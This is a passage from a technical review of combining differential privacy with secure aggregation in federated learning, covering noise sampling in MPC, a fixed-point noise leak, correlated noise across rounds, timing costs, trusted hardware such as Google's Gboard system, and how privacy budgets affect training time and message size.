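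If several servers hold additive shares of the total, the servers, rather than the clients, can add the noise. When only one of m servers may be honest, each adds noise with variance σ², so the noise in the total has variance mσ² regardless of the number of clients. If five hospitals added the noise themselves and each wanted protection even if the other four colluded, the variance would be 5σ². Using two independent servers would reduce it to 2σ².

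A client also can't subtract noise that it never saw. In some protocols, each client receives several encrypted noise values and picks one without being able to read it. The work grows with the number of values offered. Of the systems that Capano and colleagues reviewed, only those that add noise once, to the finished model, use this method.

### Drawing the noise jointly

The collusion margin becomes unnecessary if nobody who sees the noisy result knows the noise. The method with the least overhead is to have a separate server draw the noise and send it encrypted to the servers that hold the total. Capano and colleagues estimate that this makes a federated round about 10% longer. The separate server must never see the noisy result, because it could then subtract the noise.

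Several servers can avoid this trust assumption by drawing the noise inside MPC. For each random bit they need, every server contributes a secret bit of its own, and the servers add these bits modulo 2. The result is random as long as one server is honest, and no server knows it. The servers then combine the bits into two random numbers between 0 and 1, u₁ and u₂, and turn them into a Gaussian value with a standard formula, the Box–Muller transform:

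z = √(−2 ln u₁) · cos(2πu₂)

An ordinary processor does this almost instantly. In MPC, the servers hold only shares of u₁ and u₂. They can add shared numbers without communicating, but they must exchange messages for every multiplication, and approximating a logarithm or a cosine takes many multiplications. If 200 multiplications must run one after another and each exchange takes 100 milliseconds, a single noise value takes 20 seconds. Comparing two shared numbers is also slow, because the servers usually have to break them into bits first.

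Discrete Gaussian noise takes even longer. The usual algorithm proposes a value, tests it and tries again if the test fails. The number of attempts would reveal something about the noise, so the servers must always run enough attempts to make failure very unlikely. Capano and colleagues measured these times, in seconds, over a simulated long-distance network:

| Servers | Laplace | Gaussian | Discrete Gaussian |
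|---|---|---|---|
| Three, one honest but curious | 6.2 | 18.6 | 232.6 |
| Three, one malicious | 7.4 | 18.8 | 261.6 |
| Two, one malicious | 34.9 | 107.2 | 1,638.1 |

Sampling was about ten times faster on a local network, but Skellam noise, which a client can easily draw on its own, still took about 20 minutes.

In a separate test on a local network with 100 clients, processing one batch took 0.25 seconds when clients drew their own noise and 3.11 seconds when servers drew it jointly. Capano and colleagues describe the joint step as generating a single Gaussian value. Training needs one for every parameter, so the slowdown for a whole model could be much greater.

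Joint sampling also doesn't fit every form of secure aggregation. In SecAgg, the server learns the total as soon as it removes the masks, so the updates must already contain the noise. Joint sampling suits systems with additive shares, where the servers can add shares of the noise while the total is still hidden.

### A leak in jointly drawn noise

Many MPC protocols draw noise from a standard distribution and then multiply it by the scale they need, usually in arithmetic with a fixed number of fractional digits. Fu and Wang (2026) found a flaw in this method in *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy*.

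Suppose the servers store two decimal places and need noise with a scale of 10. They draw 0.37 and multiply it by 10 to get 3.70. Any noise made this way ends in 0. If the true total is 5.12 with a patient's record and 5.13 without it, the last digit of the noisy total will be 2 if the record was included and 3 if it wasn't. A larger scale makes the leak worse because the noise skips more of the possible values.

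Fu and Wang list six published designs with this flaw. They attacked two of them, Orchard and DP-BREM+, by having an attacker who knows two candidate datasets guess which one produced the output. In a test of DP-BREM+, a federated learning system, with 100 clients, 26,010 parameters and a nominal ε of about 1, the attacker guessed correctly every time once the scale reached 2. Neither system's released code contains the sampler its paper describes, so Fu and Wang built both samplers from the descriptions. Their results apply to the designs but may not apply to working installations.

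Rounding the total as coarsely as the noise would close the leak but lose accuracy. Drawing the noise with extra digits would preserve accuracy but make a slow calculation slower. Fu and Wang instead draw a whole number of the smallest units, one bit at a time. They start with a distribution in which the probability of g is proportional to e^(−g/t), where t sets the width. Because g is a sum of powers of two, its probability is a product with one factor for each bit. The bits are therefore independent, and the bit worth 2^i equals 1 with probability

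e^(−2^i/t) / (1 + e^(−2^i/t)).

With t = 2, the bits worth 1, 2 and 4 equal 1 with probabilities of about 38%, 27% and 12%. Two more random bits set the sign and correct the probability of zero, which gives discrete Laplace noise. Gaussian noise needs a further step that accepts or rejects each draw.

Since no bit depends on another, the servers can generate them all at once. This cut message exchanges by a factor of 476 to 1,733 compared with an earlier program that generated the bits in sequence. With two servers and a delay of up to 100 milliseconds, the flawed method took about 19 seconds for one Laplace value and 61 seconds for one Gaussian value. For batches of 1,024 values, the new sampler was up to 1,300 times faster than the flawed method for Laplace noise and up to 550 times faster for Gaussian noise. Even so, a model with 11 million parameters would need more than 10,000 such batches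 per round.

In the sampler by Franzese and colleagues (2025), the servers look up each noise value in a prepared table without revealing which entry they used. Fu and Wang report that their own sampler is 1.5 to 53 times faster than this one on a local network and about as fast over long distances, but sends more data with sixteen parties. Keller and colleagues (2024) account for finite precision by including the probability of numerical failures in δ. Fu and Wang consider this approach slow because it uses floating-point arithmetic inside MPC.

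### Checking that clients added their noise

A client that adds no noise is hard to detect, because the masks hide its update and a very small noise value is always possible. The signatures in Dordis prove only that a client took part, not that it added noise.

A proof that a client added the right noise would have to show that the client didn't choose the noise itself and that its masked update contains that noise. For example, the client could commit to a secret seed, receive a public random number, and generate its noise from the two together. It would then need a zero-knowledge proof that it had calculated the noise correctly for every parameter, and even proving that an update is within range takes a lot of computation.

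Noise is easier to check when servers supply it. In Drynx, a system for analysing distributed datasets, the servers prepare a list of encrypted noise values, shuffle it, prove that they haven't altered the values, and use the first one. A longer list makes the chosen value harder to guess but takes proportionally more work. Joint sampling can have protection against malicious servers built in. In the three-server test by Capano and colleagues, this protection raised the time to sample a Gaussian value from 18.6 to 18.8 seconds.

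When clients draw the noise, adding extra to allow for collusion takes less computation than having each client prove that it added the right noise. A client that adds no noise weakens the total exactly as much as a colluder that subtracts its own, so a margin for ten colluders also covers any mix of ten clients that either collude or add no noise. The margin doesn't help against a client that adds far too much noise and spoils the model.

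### Noise correlated across rounds

So far, the noise in each round has been independent of the noise in the others. The model after round 100 is the starting model plus 100 noisy updates, so it contains the noise from all of them. Correlated noise reduces this build-up because the noise added in later rounds cancels part of the noise from earlier ones.

Ball, Bell-Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Stateful Aggregation*, explain the idea with a method called tree aggregation. For four rounds it uses four independent noise values, z₁ to z₄:

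| Round | Noise in the round's update | Noise in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | z₁ | z₁ |
| 2 | z₂ − z₁ | z₂ |
| 3 | z₃ | z₂ + z₃ |
| 4 | z₄ − z₂ − z₃ | z₄ |

After round 4, the model contains one noise value instead of the four it would contain with independent noise, but that value needs a larger variance. A client from round 1 contributes to the sums that z₁, z₂ and z₄ protect, so each value needs a variance of 3σ² to give the same guarantee as a single release with variance σ².

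The gain from tree aggregation is small over four rounds but grows with the number of rounds. If each client takes part only once, independent noise builds up to a variance of 1,024σ² after 1,024 rounds. With tree aggregation, each client affects at most 11 protected sums, so each noise value has a variance of 11σ². The model contains at most ten of these values at once, so its noise variance never exceeds 110σ², and it falls to 11σ² after the last round.

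Newer methods search for a better pattern of cancellation. If x is the list of updates and A is the matrix that turns it into running totals, the designer splits A into two matrices, A = BC, and releases

B(Cx + z) = Ax + Bz.

If C leaves the updates unchanged, the noise is independent and builds up. If C does all the adding, every running total gets fresh noise, but an early client's data appears in all of them, so the noise must be very large. The best choices lie in between, and a computer can find them numerically. Google already trains its keyboard's next-word prediction with correlated noise, but clients have to trust the server that adds it.

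Ordinary secure aggregation can't easily replace that server. In the second round of the example, somebody has to subtract z₁, the sum of all the clients' noise from the first round. The server mustn't learn z₁, because it could then remove the noise from the first update. The phones that drew the noise may be offline and might never take part again.

Ball and colleagues solve this by letting the server store sums that it can't read. Their protocol, secure stateful aggregation, works as follows:

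1. Each client in the first round picks a random key share. The shares add up to one overall key, which nobody knows.
2. Clients encrypt their updates and noise with their key shares. The server adds up the encrypted values, and the result is an encryption of the sum under the overall key.
3. The server combines stored sums with the planned weights while they are still encrypted. Clients in the next round use their key shares to decrypt only that combination.
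4. Each client splits its key share among random clients in the next round, so the overall key survives after the first clients have left.

Small committees of later clients hold backup shares in case someone drops out. The noise must also be increased by the usual factor of 1/(1 − γ) to allow for collusion.

Ball and colleagues calculated how much data each client would send over 1,000 rounds of training with 16-bit values, but did not measure running times. With 100,000 clients per round and 10 million parameters, a client sends 43.9 MB per upload, 2.2 times the size of the plain update. With 1,000 clients and 1,000 parameters, it sends 16.8 KB, or 8.4 times the size of the plain update. Each training step takes one operation to store values and another to reveal a result, so a phone that did both would probably send about twice as much.

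The security proof covers only honest-but-curious parties. The protocol also rounds the entries of C and uses only recent rounds for each released sum, which slightly limits the choice of cancellation patterns.

In a hospital network with fixed members, each hospital can keep the seeds for its own noise and subtract the right part in later rounds. Ordinary secure aggregation then produces correctly correlated noise in the total, so the network may not need encrypted storage. However, if a hospital leaves during training, the noise it should have cancelled stays in the model.

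## How long a protected round takes

A protected round consists of training, clipping, masking and sending, and published measurements differ on which takes longest. Secure aggregation took about nine-tenths of the round in one system, while clipping took about nine-tenths of the client's measured time in another. The results differ mainly because of model size, how often clients clip, and which steps the researchers timed.

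### Two breakdowns that disagree

Jiang and colleagues timed Dordis on rented cloud machines, with clients about as powerful as phones. They limited connections to between 2.6 and 26 MB per second and made some clients respond more slowly than others. Their models had 1 to 20 million parameters, and 16 to 100 clients took part in each round. SecAgg took 86–91% of each round's time, and leaving out the noise hardly changed this share. When they used SecAgg+ instead, it was also the main bottleneck.

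Wei and colleagues published a timing breakdown of a system called DDP-SA in April 2026. Each client clips the gradient of every record, adds Laplace noise to the sum, and splits the result into shares for three servers. Per client and round, clipping took 548 milliseconds, or 92% of the total. Sending the shares took 46 milliseconds and everything else took about 1, so secret sharing and transmission together made up less than 8%.

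| | Dordis | DDP-SA |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1–20 million parameters | 3 parameters |
| Clipping | once per round | every record |
| Method of hiding updates | masks between clients | shares for three servers |
| Period timed | whole round | client's protection steps |
| Largest part | SecAgg, 86–91% | clipping, 92% |

The DDP-SA breakdown is a poor guide to larger models. Its timings come from a three-parameter model that learns the formula y = x₁ + x₂ + 1 from 6,000 artificial examples. With two to six clients, the range Wei and colleagues used in one of their tests, each client would hold 1,000 to 3,000 examples, and clipping would take about 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds per example. A processor can scale three numbers thousands of times faster than that, so nearly all of this time must be software overhead.

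The transmission time is equally unrepresentative. Three shares of three numbers are 36 bytes at four bytes per number, so almost all of the 46 milliseconds is a fixed delay. For a model with 11 million parameters, the three shares would total 132 MB and take more than two minutes to send at 1 MB per second.

### What the DDP-SA totals show

The breakdown also covers only about 0.6 seconds of a round that lasted at least 5 seconds. It leaves out the servers' work, for example. The totals for complete training runs are more informative. The table's last column is the total time divided by the number of rounds.

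| Protection | Total time | Rounds | Seconds per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 112 min | 2,082 | 3.23 |
| MPC | 138 min | 2,070 | 4.00 |
| DP | 172 min | 2,444 | 4.22 |
| Both | 203 min | 2,436 | 5.00 |

Wei and colleagues report times per round ranging from 6.46 seconds without protection to 10 seconds with both differential privacy and secure multi-party computation. Their paper contains two sets of round counts, one exactly half the other (1,041 instead of 2,082, for example). They probably used the smaller counts, since dividing the total times by those counts gives the reported seconds per round. The larger counts would halve these times. It is unclear which set is correct, but the ratios between the four runs are the same either way.

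With both protections, training took 1.81 times as long as with neither. Each round took about 1.55 times as long, and there were about 1.17 times as many rounds. MPC alone added 0.77 seconds to a round and DP alone added 0.99, so MPC accounted for about 44% of the extra time per round, far more than the 8% in the client breakdown. Using both added 1.77 seconds to a round, almost exactly the 1.76-second sum of their separate increases.

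Over the whole run, MPC alone added 26 minutes and DP alone added 60, but both together added 91, five more than the sum of the two. Most of those five minutes come from the extra rounds in the runs with DP, because every extra round also needs secret sharing.

DP may not be responsible for all of those extra rounds. The runs without DP used ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, while those with DP used Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, with a learning rate of 0.001. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this choice can affect the number of rounds. A fair test would use the same optimiser with and without noise, or tune the optimiser separately for each run.

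DDP-SA's higher accuracy than DP alone probably comes from random variation between runs. It explained 96.7% of the variation in the test data, compared with 93.6% for DP alone, but clients added the same amount of noise in both cases, and secret sharing doesn't change the total apart from rounding. The stated ε of 0.1 applies to a single round, so the privacy guarantee over the whole of training is weaker. By the paper's composition formula, 2,436 rounds give a total ε of about 47 with δ = 0.0001.

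### A simple cost model

The total training time is roughly

T = R × (L + C + A).

R is the number of rounds, L is the time for ordinary local training, C is the extra time for clipping, and A is the time for aggregation, including the upload. The examples below use a model with 11 million parameters, sent at 20 bits per parameter, so each upload is 27.5 MB.

Suppose 100 phones train for 30 seconds each, clip once per round and upload at 1 MB per second. At the speeds of the 2017 SecAgg prototype, a client needs about 19 seconds to generate its masks. If 10 phones drop out, the server needs about 294 seconds on one processor core to rebuild the masks. The upload takes another 27.5 seconds, so A, the sum of these three times, is about 340 seconds, or 92% of the round. This is close to the share Jiang and colleagues measured.

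Suppose five hospitals upload at 10 MB per second. Each goes through 6,000 records five times per round at 500 records per second, so ordinary training takes 60 seconds. If clipping every record halves the speed, as it did for some image networks in recent benchmarks, C is another 60 seconds. Aggregation takes about 5 seconds, including 3 for the upload.

| Setting | L | C | A | Largest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
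| 100 phones, client-level privacy | 30 s | almost 0 | 340 s | aggregation |
| 5 hospitals, client-level privacy | 60 s | almost 0 | 5 s | training |
| 5 hospitals, patient-level privacy, aggregating once per round | 60 s | 60 s | 5 s | training and clipping |
| 5 hospitals, patient-level privacy, aggregating after every batch | 60 s | 60 s | 81 min | aggregation |

The last row shows that the frequency of aggregation matters. With batches of 32, each hospital takes about 937 training steps per round. If every step needs a 5-second aggregation, secure aggregation takes up nearly all of the round, even in a small network. Clipping adds 2 milliseconds per record in this example, so it takes longer than aggregation only if each hospital processes more than about 2,600 records between aggregations. Larger batches would reduce the number of aggregations.

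These figures depend heavily on the implementation. If the phones' server spread its work over 16 cores, A would fall from 340 to about 65 seconds, though aggregation would still take two-thirds of the round. Without dropouts, A would take about 76 seconds on a single core. The model excludes downloads and time spent waiting for clients to become available.

Training time is proportional to the number of rounds, R, so noise can lengthen training even if adding it takes no time. A breakdown of a single round cannot show this increase. If the phones needed 117 rounds instead of 100 because of the noise, training would take another 105 minutes, about 96 of them for secure aggregation.

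### Overlapping computing and sending

Aggregation uses the clients' processors, the network and the server's processors mostly one after another. Jiang and colleagues found that the server's processors could be idle for up to 53% of a round, the clients' processors for up to 63% and the network for up to 93%. They reduced this idle time with pipelining, which splits each update into chunks and aggregates the chunks separately, so a client can mask its second chunk while it uploads the first. Splitting the update doesn't change the result, because secure aggregation adds each parameter separately, and it doesn't weaken the security, because every chunk goes through the same protocol.

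Dordis divides the work into five stages:

1. Clients add noise to their updates and mask them.
2. Clients upload the masked updates.
3. The server handles dropouts, removes the masks and updates the model.
4. The server sends out the result.
5. Clients decode and use it.

Suppose the first three stages take 60, 30 and 60 seconds, leaving aside the other two. Without pipelining, they take 150 seconds in total. If the update is split into three equal chunks, the stages take 20, 10 and 20 seconds per chunk. The server finishes the first chunk after 50 seconds and another every 20 seconds, so the whole update is ready after 90 seconds. The total can't fall below 60 seconds with any number of chunks, because the clients and the server each have 60 seconds of work to do.

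Using too many chunks slows things down again. Jiang and colleagues estimate the time one chunk spends in a stage as

β₁ · d/m + β₂ · m + β₃,

where d is the size of the update and m is the number of chunks. The first term is the work on the chunk itself. The second reflects chunks competing for the same device, for example when a phone has to divide its processor between masking and sending. The third is a fixed cost per chunk. In the example, if β₂ is 0.1 seconds and β₃ is 1 second, the best choice is six chunks, which take about 88 seconds. Twenty chunks would take about 130. Dordis estimates the three constants from short test runs and then picks the fastest number of chunks.

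In these tests, pipelining made rounds up to 2.4 times faster. The largest speed-up came with XNoise, the scheme that removes surplus noise. The gain depended on the size of the model and the number of clients:

| Model | Clients per round | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million parameters | 100 | negligible |
| 11 million parameters | 16 | 1.3–1.5 times |
| 11 million parameters | 100 | 1.7–2.0 times |

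With 20 million parameters, rounds were about twice as fast or better.

Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up one part of a task. If aggregation takes a fraction p of the round and becomes s times faster, the whole round becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. With p = 0.9 and s = 2.8, the round is about 2.4 times faster. Even if aggregation took no time at all, the round would be only 10 times faster, because the other tenth would remain.

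Aggregation takes 93–95% of a round for larger models and 89–93% for smaller ones. Jiang and colleagues use the law to argue that this is why larger models gain more, but it explains very little of the difference. If a round becomes 1.4 times faster at p = 0.91, the same improvement in aggregation would make it only 1.42 times faster at p = 0.94. Aggregation itself must therefore speed up more for larger models, probably because the fixed overhead per chunk matters less when the chunks are big.

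The law also shows where faster aggregation isn't worth the effort. In DDP-SA, MPC added 0.77 seconds to a 5-second round, so removing it entirely would make the round about 1.2 times faster. For the five hospitals that aggregate once per round with patient-level privacy, eliminating aggregation time would save 4% of the total time, while halving the extra time for clipping would save 24%.

### Aggregating inside trusted hardware

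A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's operator can't read. It can replace the cryptography used in secure aggregation. Clients first check which program the TEE is running, a step called remote attestation. As *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) explains, the hardware produces a report with a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the program, signed with a key that the manufacturer has endorsed. If the hash matches a program the client trusts, the client encrypts its update so that only the TEE can read it. The TEE sums the updates, adds noise and releases only the noisy total.

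In the example with 100 phones, this would remove nearly all the time spent on masks. The upload would still take 27.5 seconds, but decrypting and adding the updates would take only a few seconds more. A round would last about one minute instead of six.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) also avoids most of the costs of combining DP with MPC. It draws the noise once, after it is clear which clients have finished, so the noise needs no correction for dropouts or collusion. The updates don't need to fit into modular arithmetic, and the TEE can store earlier noise and cancel it in later rounds. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) cites the fragility and overhead of cryptographic distributed DP as reasons for using TEEs. *Private Computation Space* (2026) describes a farming system whose developers also chose TEEs because of the computing power MPC needs.

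### Google's system for training keyboard models

Google already uses TEEs to train models for Gboard, its Android keyboard. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe a system in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates:

1. A phone checks a public log for the programs that may process its data.
2. It encrypts the data with a key from a key service, which also runs in TEEs, and uploads it once.
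3. The key service releases the decryption key only to the approved programs.
4. A group of TEEs trains the model with DP and releases noisy versions of it.

This departs from the original idea of federated learning, in which raw data never leaves the device. In return, training no longer has to wait for phones. Under the old system, one training run for an English model took 85 days to complete 8,616 rounds, or about 14 minutes per round. In a 38-day run for a Japanese model, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed. Most of the others never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished any. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

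An English model took three weeks to train, and the production model it was tested against took two months. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, typing speed and the rate at which users changed suggestions stayed about the same. The old system also had to wait for phones to be charging and on Wi-Fi, so these times don't show how much slower MPC is than trusted hardware. Daly and colleagues don't report how much of each round in the old system was spent on secure aggregation.

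The privacy budget, measured in concentrated DP, was also a third as large. By the conversion formula used earlier, with δ = 0.00001, ε fell from about 6.1 to 3.4. Much of the improvement comes from better scheduling. Because all the uploads are available from the start, the program can spread each phone's contributions evenly over the rounds. Over 5,000 rounds, a phone contributed at most three times, with at least 1,822 rounds between contributions. Under the old system, it could contribute up to eight times, with as few as 561 rounds in between. For the same privacy budget, the new schedule needed a noise multiplier of 5.16 instead of 9.54.

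The system also has to preserve the privacy guarantee when a machine fails. If it repeated a round with fresh noise after releasing the first result, the two results together would reveal more than planned. The TEEs therefore save their progress in encrypted form, and the key service prevents them from restarting from a point before the last released result. The keys also expire, so if they last 30 days and the phones take six days to upload their data, training has to finish in the remaining 24.

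So far, Google has trained models with up to 10 million parameters this way, on as few as 14 machines. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need TEEs with GPUs and faster communication between machines. Google also has to pay for the computing that phones used to do, which now runs on its servers.

### Apple's different use of trusted hardware

Apple also runs large TEE-like systems, called Private Cloud Compute, to answer AI requests that are too complex for a phone. Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026) that some of this work would move to Google's data centres. This work involves running finished models, not combining updates from many users.

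Apple has published different methods for learning from user data. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes training an app-selection model on users' devices and sending only model updates to a central server. *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* describes a system that counts what people photograph at popular places. Phones add noise to their data and use additive secret sharing to split it between two servers, each of which adds more noise so that users don't have to trust either one. Additive secret sharing suits simple counts because the data each phone sends is short.

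### What users must trust

SecAgg requires users to trust the cryptography and enough of the other clients, while TEEs require them to trust the chip manufacturer, the security of the hardware, and the people who check the published programs. A hardware flaw could expose the decrypted data even if every program were correct. For Gboard, such a flaw would expose the training data itself, whereas a break in SecAgg would expose updates.

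Someone who controls a machine can infer secrets through side channels, which are indirect signs such as timing or patterns of memory access. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, note that researchers regularly find new side channels in TEEs and expect to find more. Their system for Google therefore runs a one-message protocol with a committee of phones, similar to Willow, inside the TEEs. The servers never hold an individual phone's data in readable form, so a hardware flaw wouldn't expose it.

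Google is using this combination for statistics about Android's safety features, which need only sums. It would be harder to use for the new Gboard training, where the TEEs have to read the training data to compute gradients. The phones could go back to computing the gradients and send them through the one-message protocol, but training would then depend again on when phones are available.

For a small hospital network that aggregates once per round, TEEs would save only a few seconds. Accuracy is the stronger reason to use them, since no extra noise is needed to guard against colluding hospitals. Hospitals that aggregate after every batch would save more time, but sending 937 updates of 27.5 MB would still take about 43 minutes per round. Uploading encrypted records once, as Gboard users' phones do, would avoid these repeated transfers, but patient data would then leave the hospital, which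 many networks adopted federated learning to prevent.

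## How privacy strength affects speed

Stronger privacy (a smaller ε) doesn't make a round of training slower, since larger noise takes no longer to draw and the masks don't depend on its size. It affects the total time indirectly, by limiting the number of rounds and by requiring larger batches or more clients to keep the same accuracy. It can also save time, because a noisier update fits into a shorter message.

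### How many rounds the budget allows

Suppose each round has ε = 0.1, the setting in DDP-SA, and training takes 1,000 rounds. Basic composition adds the values to get 100, which is no protection. Wei and colleagues instead use advanced composition, which gives a smaller total because a round that happens to reveal a lot is usually offset by others that reveal little. For k rounds, the total is

ε(total) = ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ′)) + k · ε · (e^ε − 1).

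Here δ′ is a small extra probability that the bound fails. With δ′ = 0.0001, the two terms are 13.6 and 10.5, so the total is about 24. Concentrated DP gives about 18.6 for the same rounds.

| Accounting method | Total ε after 1,000 rounds | Rounds allowed for a total ε of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 100 | 80 |
| Advanced composition | 24 | 193 |
| Concentrated DP | 18.6 | 248 |

Better accounting allows three times as many rounds with the same noise. The newest methods, which calculate the distribution of the privacy loss numerically instead of bounding it, bring a smaller improvement. Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues (2026) compared such a method with Rényi DP in *HIV-PrivFed*, a study of HIV risk prediction in 13 European cities, and found that the numerical method gave a total privacy loss 5–7% lower.

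Random sampling can strengthen privacy much more. If each round includes a given client with a probability of 1%, and the attacker can't tell which clients took part, an ε of 0.1 falls to about 0.001 for that round. This reduction doesn't apply against a server that picked the clients itself.

With a fixed amount of noise, a stricter privacy budget allows fewer training rounds. For example, with a noise multiplier of 10, δ = 0.00001 and clients that take part in every round, a total ε of 8 allows 209 rounds under the conversion formula for concentrated DP, while a total ε of 1 allows only four. Few models would be useful after four rounds. Running all 209 rounds at a total ε of 1 would require about 7.1 times as much noise in each round.

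### Larger batches and more clients

The noise added to a sum doesn't grow with the number of contributions, so a designer can offset 7.1 times as much noise by summing about 7.1 times as many gradients or updates. For patient-level privacy, a batch of 32 records would grow to about 230, and each step would take about seven times as much computation.

Strengthening client-level privacy means raising the number of clients per round from 100 to about 700. The extra clients train at the same time as the others, so local training takes no longer, but secure aggregation does. With SecAgg, 11 million parameters and 10% dropout, the server has to rebuild 990 masks for 100 clients and 44,730 for 700. At the speed of the 2017 prototype, this takes one processor core about five minutes for 100 clients and 3.7 hours for 700. With SecAgg+, where each client shares masks with only a few neighbours, the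 server's work would grow roughly tenfold instead of 45-fold.

Larger batches also use up the privacy budget faster. For the smallest city in their study, Rahman and colleagues calculated a total ε of 45.5 for batches of 8, 66.1 for 16 and 92.9 for 32, with the same noise and the same number of passes through the data. But batches of 8 take 720 steps, compared with 180 for batches of 32, and the noise in each averaged gradient is four times as large. Clients that ran secure aggregation after every step would also run it four times as often.

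### Why stronger privacy allows shorter messages

In the discrete noise methods described earlier, stronger privacy takes more bits per number. Chen, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2022), in *The Fundamental Price of Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, showed that the whole message can nevertheless shrink, because the client can send far fewer numbers. To match the accuracy of central DP, each client needs to send about

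min(n²ε², d) bits,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of clients per round, d is the number of parameters, and ε is the budget for one round, which is roughly the total budget divided by the square root of the number of rounds. The method of Kairouz and colleagues needs about d · log(d/ε²) bits, which increases as ε falls.

For 1,000 clients, 1,500 rounds and a total ε of 10, the privacy budget per round is about 0.26. If n is the number of clients and ε is the budget per round, n²ε² is about 67,000. A model with 4 million parameters has 60 times that number. Halving the total budget to 5 reduces n²ε² to about 17,000.

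The formula comes from comparing two errors. For a model with d parameters and a clipping bound of c, privacy noise adds a squared error of about c²d/(n²ε²) to the average update, ignoring constants. Compressing the d parameters into m numbers adds an error of about c²d/m. The two errors are equal when m = n²ε², and sending more numbers would mostly add detail that the noise hides.

The compression has to work with secure aggregation, so adding compressed updates must give the same result as compressing their sum. Suppose a model has four parameters and each client may send two numbers. The parameters are randomly grouped and given plus or minus signs, and all clients use the same groups and signs. Here, the first number is parameter 1 minus parameter 3, and the second is parameter 2 plus parameter 4. A client with the update (5, 0, 1, 2) sends 4 and 2, and a client with (3, 1, 0, 0) sends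 3 and 1. The server receives the totals 7 and 3, the same numbers it would get by compressing the sum of the updates, (8, 1, 1, 2). It estimates the four parameters as 7, 3, −7 and 3. The third estimate is badly wrong, but the estimates are correct on average over the random choices of groups and signs. Another common compression method, keeping only each client's largest values, doesn't give the same result when applied before and after adding the updates.

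Clients can't send much shorter messages than the formula gives, because the server can recover only the sum of the messages, which is no longer than one of them. If 1,000 clients each send b bits, the server still gets only b bits of information, so each message must be long enough to describe the whole average. This lower limit applies to methods whose estimates are correct on average.

Chen and colleagues compressed updates for a next-word prediction model with about 4 million parameters and 1,000 clients per round. With a relative accuracy loss of up to 4%, they could send about a quarter of the numbers without noise, a fifth with a noise multiplier of 0.3, and a tenth with a multiplier of 0.5. The table shows results for a noise multiplier of 0.5.

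| Share of numbers sent | Bits per number | Upload | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 5 MB | 21.2% |
| One fifth | 12 | 1.2 MB | 21.1% |
| One tenth | 12 | 0.6 MB | 20.7% |

The smallest upload is 1.2 bits per parameter, though Chen and colleagues give a figure of under 1.78 bits in the abstract of the conference version. Updates for an image model with a million parameters could be compressed to 0.24 bits per parameter with a relative loss of at most 1%. Training a smaller model with about 200,000 parameters instead gave a score more than 5 percentage points lower than compressing the large model's updates to the same size.

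These tests used fairly weak privacy, with ε around 10 at a noise multiplier of 0.5. The theory predicts that stronger privacy would let updates compress even further.

Compression also reduces the work of masking, since the client masks only the numbers it sends. In the earlier example with 100 phones, secure aggregation and the upload took 340 seconds of a 370-second round. If that model could also be compressed tenfold, these steps would take about 34 seconds, and the round would last just over a minute.

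By this formula, message length stays the same if a designer makes up for a smaller ε by adding clients in proportion. For example, seven times as many clients with a seventh of the budget per round leaves nε, and therefore the message length, unchanged. In a small network, however, messages can be this short only because the noise hides almost everything the clients send. With five hospitals, 100 rounds and a total ε of 8 for client-level privacy, which the formula assumes, n²ε² is only 16.

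*PREAMBLE* (2025) proposes sending random blocks of the update instead of mixing parameters together. For example, a client could divide 11 million parameters into 11,000 blocks and send 1,100 of them, multiplying their values by 10 so that the result is correct on average. The client would then send about a tenth of the numbers, plus a small amount of extra data for each block. For a wide range of block sizes, the tradeoff between privacy and accuracy was nearly as good as with ordinary Gaussian noise.

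### Several local steps per aggregation

Clients can also save time by running more local training steps between aggregations. Each extra step uses additional privacy budget under patient-level privacy, but not under client-level privacy.

*On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Heikkilä, 2024) describes the choice hospitals faced under earlier methods. They could run secure aggregation after every step and share the work of adding noise, or they could take several steps at a time, but then each hospital had to add enough noise to protect its patients on its own. With ten hospitals, the second option makes the noise in the sum about 3.2 times as large.

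Treating the finished update as a single release doesn't solve the problem. If one patient's gradient has length at most C in each step, its contributions over S steps can add up to SC, so the noise has to grow as well. Heikkilä accounts for the steps separately:

1. In every local step, each of N hospitals adds noise with standard deviation σC/√N to its clipped gradients.
2. If the hospitals released the sum of their gradients after each step, every sum would contain noise of σC. Composition gives the total ε for all S sums.
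3. The hospitals actually release only the total of those sums. Because of post-processing immunity, adding up private results can't weaken their guarantee.

An earlier scheme, from *Concentrated Differentially Private and Utility Preserving Federated Learning* (2020), also combined noisy gradients, several local steps and secure aggregation. Heikkilä's proof covers a wider range of noise types, including Skellam noise.

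Composition normally lets each step depend on results that earlier steps have released, but here a hospital's next step depends on its local model, which contains only that hospital's small share of the noise. Heikkilä assumes that each step is private whatever the local model's state, and concludes that this dependence does no harm. A hospital network should have this part of the proof checked before relying on it. The analysis also assumes that no record appears at two hospitals and that all hospitals use the same number of steps, learning rate and clipping bound, though Heikkilä discusses ways to relax these conditions.

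Taking more local steps per round could save a lot of time. Heikkilä trained a simple image classifier with ten clients at a fixed privacy budget. Training took roughly ten times as many rounds when clients took one step per round as when they made a full pass through their data, which was about 19 steps. In a test on clothing images limited to 20 rounds, a full pass per round raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points. On income data from 51 US regions, which differed in size and content, the gain was about 4 points. Existing theory for this kind of training predicts no benefit from extra local steps, so it's hard to know in advance how many to use. The experiments assumed a trusted aggregator and didn't run an actual secure aggregation protocol.

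Aggregating less often saves time but does not use less of the privacy budget. Rahman and colleagues calculated that 10 rounds with three passes through the data each gave exactly the same ε as 30 rounds with one pass each, but needed a third as many aggregations.

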